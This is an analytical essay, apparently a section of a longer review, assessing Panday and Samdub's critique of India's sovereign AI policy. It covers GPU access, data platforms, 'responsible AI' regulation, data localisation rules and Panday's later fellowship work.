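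Panday and Samdub's figure for India is now far out of date. By late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 GPUs, 58 times as many as AIRAWAT, at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees an hour. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 at a single site in Memphis that year. By simple count, the gap had narrowed from about fifteen to one to about five to one. This count overstates India's position, because several private companies own the mission's GPUs and many users share them, while xAI can use its chips together on one model. Panday and Samdub were too pessimistic about how quickly the state could widen access, but they were right that it would do so through private data centres and foreign chips.

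Suppose a start-up in Pune wants to build a Hindi speech model. It rents GPUs through the mission, but Nvidia designed them in California and a Taiwanese company made them. It takes recordings from Bhashini, the state's language data programme, to which a Google-backed project is a major contributor. It might then adapt a model from Meta, as the Indian company Sarvam did for OpenHathi, its first Hindi model. Although the state pays part of its costs, the start-up still depends on foreign companies for its chips, data and base model.

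Sarvam has since moved further up this chain. In April 2025 the government chose it to train a model from scratch on the mission's GPUs, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented two such models. Its work weakens the chapter's account of Indian developers building mostly on other people's models, but does not affect the point about chips.

The government has built closer ties with foreign suppliers. In their joint paper, *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026), the Washington think tanks SCSP and ORF America welcome a 21-year tax holiday for foreign investment in Indian data centres. The United States has also invited India to join Pax Silica, its initiative to coordinate AI and chip supply chains among allies (Mittal, 2026). Abhivardhan (2026) sees the contest between the United States and China as an opportunity for India and other middle powers.

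Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* argues that a country may not need wholly indigenous technology to count as sovereign. According to a column in Business Standard, India built software services exports of $163 billion a year with almost no part in developing the underlying hardware. This is a serious objection to Panday and Samdub, who never say how much dependence would be tolerable. But Indian software exporters could buy ordinary processors freely and seldom had to worry that a supplier state would use rationing as leverage. That risk is greater with GPUs. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on GPU exports to most countries, including India, though it withdrew them in May before they took effect.

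### Data platforms as industrial policy

India's planners thought data was the country's real advantage. MeitY's expert group proposed an India Datasets Platform to collect anonymised data from government departments and offer it to researchers and companies. Chandrasekhar said only Indian start-ups would have access. The AI Now Institute chapter therefore treats the platform as a possible tool of industrial policy, in which the state would pay to assemble the data and domestic firms would get privileged access to it.

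MeitY also proposed a National Data Management Office that would run the exchange, set its standards and audit it. Panday had criticised NPCI, which runs UPI, for a similar mix of roles.

Panday and Samdub accept that the public platform model produced results in identity and payments, but doubt that it will do the same for AI. They argue that such platforms need continuing subsidy and at best help Indian firms replace imports at home, with little hope of success in markets that lack the same support. The government opened a data platform, AIKosh, in March 2025.

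There is some evidence of demand abroad. In March 2025, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, described how several countries of the Global South had adopted Indian-style digital public infrastructure, according to ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Fellows at the 2025 Raisina Dialogue in New Delhi*. But adopting a public design is not the same as paying for Indian AI, so the chapter's doubt remains.

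Panday and Samdub's conclusion that most private AI development in India serves business customers, the country's traditional strength, is better supported. Ministers talk about farming, health care and education, but a 2023 survey of more than seventy Indian generative AI start-ups found 30% working on code and data, 27% on audio and video, and 21% on text and chatbots. Panday and Samdub also note that AI threatens India's large outsourcing firms by automating back-office work, and that policy had largely ignored those firms' needs. *AI and India's National Interest*, a December 2024 brief from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, cites the chapter and shares its concern about competitiveness, but reaches the more urgent conclusion that India's exports depend on rapid adoption of AI across the whole country.

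### "Responsible AI" and state control

The chapter's most serious criticism is that the language of ethics, safety and trust helps the government control companies but does not address harms to people. One of its examples is DigiYatra, a facial recognition system for airports. NITI Aayog used DigiYatra to show how its responsible AI principles would work, and recommended a strong legal framework for personal data. The government kept promoting the system without such a framework, and passengers complained that airport staff had enrolled them without consent.

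The chapter's other main example occurred only days before publication. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot gave controversial answers about Modi, and Chandrasekhar said they broke India's IT rules and criminal law. On 1 March MeitY issued an advisory that told companies to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Chandrasekhar said that start-ups need not worry, but Panday and Samdub point out that the advisory did not exempt them. They also observe that flawed Indian models had not faced the same scrutiny.

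MeitY backed down within two weeks. After protests from AI companies and investors, it issued a new advisory on 15 March that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label unreliable output. The episode shows that officials were willing to seek control over AI developers, but it is weak evidence of lasting state power over them because industry was able to make officials retreat.

The rules on online content are stronger evidence. In February 2026 the government gave platforms three hours to disable access to synthetic content that it deems unlawful. Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* links this to potential censorship, citing *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and India's Internet Freedom Foundation. Three hours gives a platform little time to check whether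 an order or its own judgment is sound, which creates the danger of over-removal that Panday described in 2015.

The state has asked for much less on everything other than content. MeitY's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". They rely on existing law and voluntary commitments, and reject a separate AI law for now. Fairness is one of the principles, but a voluntary commitment gives no new legal claim to a worker dismissed by an automated system or a family that loses its rations through a software error. Panday and Samdub had warned that workers' rights, exclusion and bias would go unaddressed, and their prediction has held up well here.

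Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of the Indian group IT for Change make the same complaint in *We need to remove the halo around AI and the myth* (Kalia, 2026), criticising a "market-first" and "light touch" approach that lets technology companies extend surveillance without safeguards. Officials have at least begun to discuss jobs. NITI Aayog lists an article on the risk that entry-level work may become scarce.

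The chapter also criticised MeitY for consulting selected groups and leaving out civil society and labour organisations. MeitY had a chance to consult more widely when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Before the summit, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, praised the plans for their focus on inclusion and called for equitable participation. Afterwards, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and rights groups, reported that critical conversations were "largely absent from the main Summit proceedings". It was describing the value of a side event for civil society, so it had some interest in drawing that contrast. Still, the summit did include official side events, which is more than the chapter's account of closed consultations would suggest.

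### The government's case

Supporters of the policy would say that Panday and Samdub measure it against the wrong goal. Chandrasekhar said that sovereign AI should serve health care, agriculture, public administration and translation, not just compete with the makers of generative models. NITI Aayog lists recent articles whose titles similarly present impact as the proper benchmark for AI's success and India as a potential leader in spreading the technology. On this view, a poor country gains most by using AI widely and cheaply. Supporters would also argue that early regulation would burden young companies when laws against fraud and unlawful content already exist.

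India has strengths that suit such a plan. The Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work reports that India has the second-largest number of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and the second-highest rate of AI skills in the world. The mission's cheap GPUs give people with these skills computing power for their projects.

This answers the criticism about chips well but the criticism about rights poorly, since a cheap GPU doesn't help a passenger whose face is in a database without her consent. Panday and Samdub also caution that 2024 was an election year and that Indian technology policy is always partly political branding. Their example is the supercomputer, which is named after a divine elephant in Hindu mythology.

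### Data rules and smaller companies

Panday returned to the subject in *Sovereign data strategies*, an essay she wrote alone on whether restrictions on data help or hinder Indian AI. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) published it in English on 10 January 2025, and Hindi and Marathi versions followed. The essay reuses the two-part account of data sovereignty from her 2023 paper and some sentences from the AI Now chapter, and focuses on restriction.

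Her examples show how varied the restrictions had become. India blocked TikTok and other Chinese-owned apps in June 2020 on security grounds. In 2022 it told providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic, to keep customers' names, addresses and other records for five years, and NordVPN removed its servers from the country. The 2023 data protection law contains no general duty to store data in India. But draft rules, published a week before the essay, would let the government specify categories of personal data that "significant data fiduciaries" could not send abroad. The government designates these organisations using criteria that include the volume and sensitivity of the data they hold.

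Panday argues against this. She says that Indian companies may still struggle to use data stored in India, because whoever holds it may refuse to share it, and that they can sometimes use data stored abroad. In her view, international agreements would serve India better. She also argues that large firms can afford domestic data infrastructure, but that local storage and processing rules will probably make it harder for small and medium-sized firms to train models and offer AI services.

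The first argument is sound, but the second needs more support. The draft rule applied to designated organisations, and a small start-up is unlikely to be one. A small firm also doesn't have to build a data centre, since it can rent space from the cloud companies whose Indian expansion she describes. It could still suffer indirectly, through higher prices or a smaller choice of foreign services, but the essay has no cost figures to show this. The essay also lists Microsoft's plan to spend about $80 billion on data centres among the signs of growth in India. That was Microsoft's worldwide budget, and its announcement for India the same week was for $3 billion.

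The government issued the final rules in November 2025, according to the Indian software company TCS. They kept the power to restrict transfers by significant data fiduciaries, which Panday had identified earlier. The rules gave companies up to eighteen months to meet most of their duties, and her prediction about smaller firms will be hard to test until those firms have operated under the rules for a while.

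### The US–India fellowship and later appearances

Panday wrote the essay as a fellow in the *U.S.-India AI Fellowship Program*, which the Observer Research Foundation ran jointly with its American sister organisation, ORF America. The programme had twenty fellows, ten from each country, and aimed to produce policy research and build ties between people working on AI in India and the United States. It ran from October 2024 to September 2025, according to Kuehn and Nandi's *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (2025).

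The fellowship brought her into contact with institutions she had criticised. Her cohort included a programme director at the government's IndiaAI Mission and a fellow from iSPIRT, whose volunteers had helped design UPI. According to Internet Governance Project notices, she was at the Observer Research Foundation's Middle East conference in Abu Dhabi on 28 and 29 January 2025, and at the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference in New Delhi, from 17 to 19 March. In New Delhi the fellows discussed early findings from their research and had a closed meeting with Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, according to ORF America. There is no public record of what Panday said at either event.

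The fellowship ended in September 2025 with a sixteen-chapter volume, and Kuehn and Nandi do not list Panday among the contributors. In June that year she had returned to an earlier subject, moderating a session in Norway called "Should WSIS End?", according to the Internet Governance Project's announcement. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) is the United Nations process that created the Internet Governance Forum.

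The January 2025 essay is Panday's clearest signed statement on AI since the chapter. The Internet Governance Project has published a good deal on AI in 2026, including a post critical of Anthropic's position on pausing AI development, but its index gives no bylines, and a colleague's post is not evidence of Panday's opinion. Neither the chapter nor the essay takes a position on catastrophic risk from AI. When Panday and Samdub discuss safety, they mean surveillance, exclusion, bias, misinformation and who gets to decide what counts as a harm.
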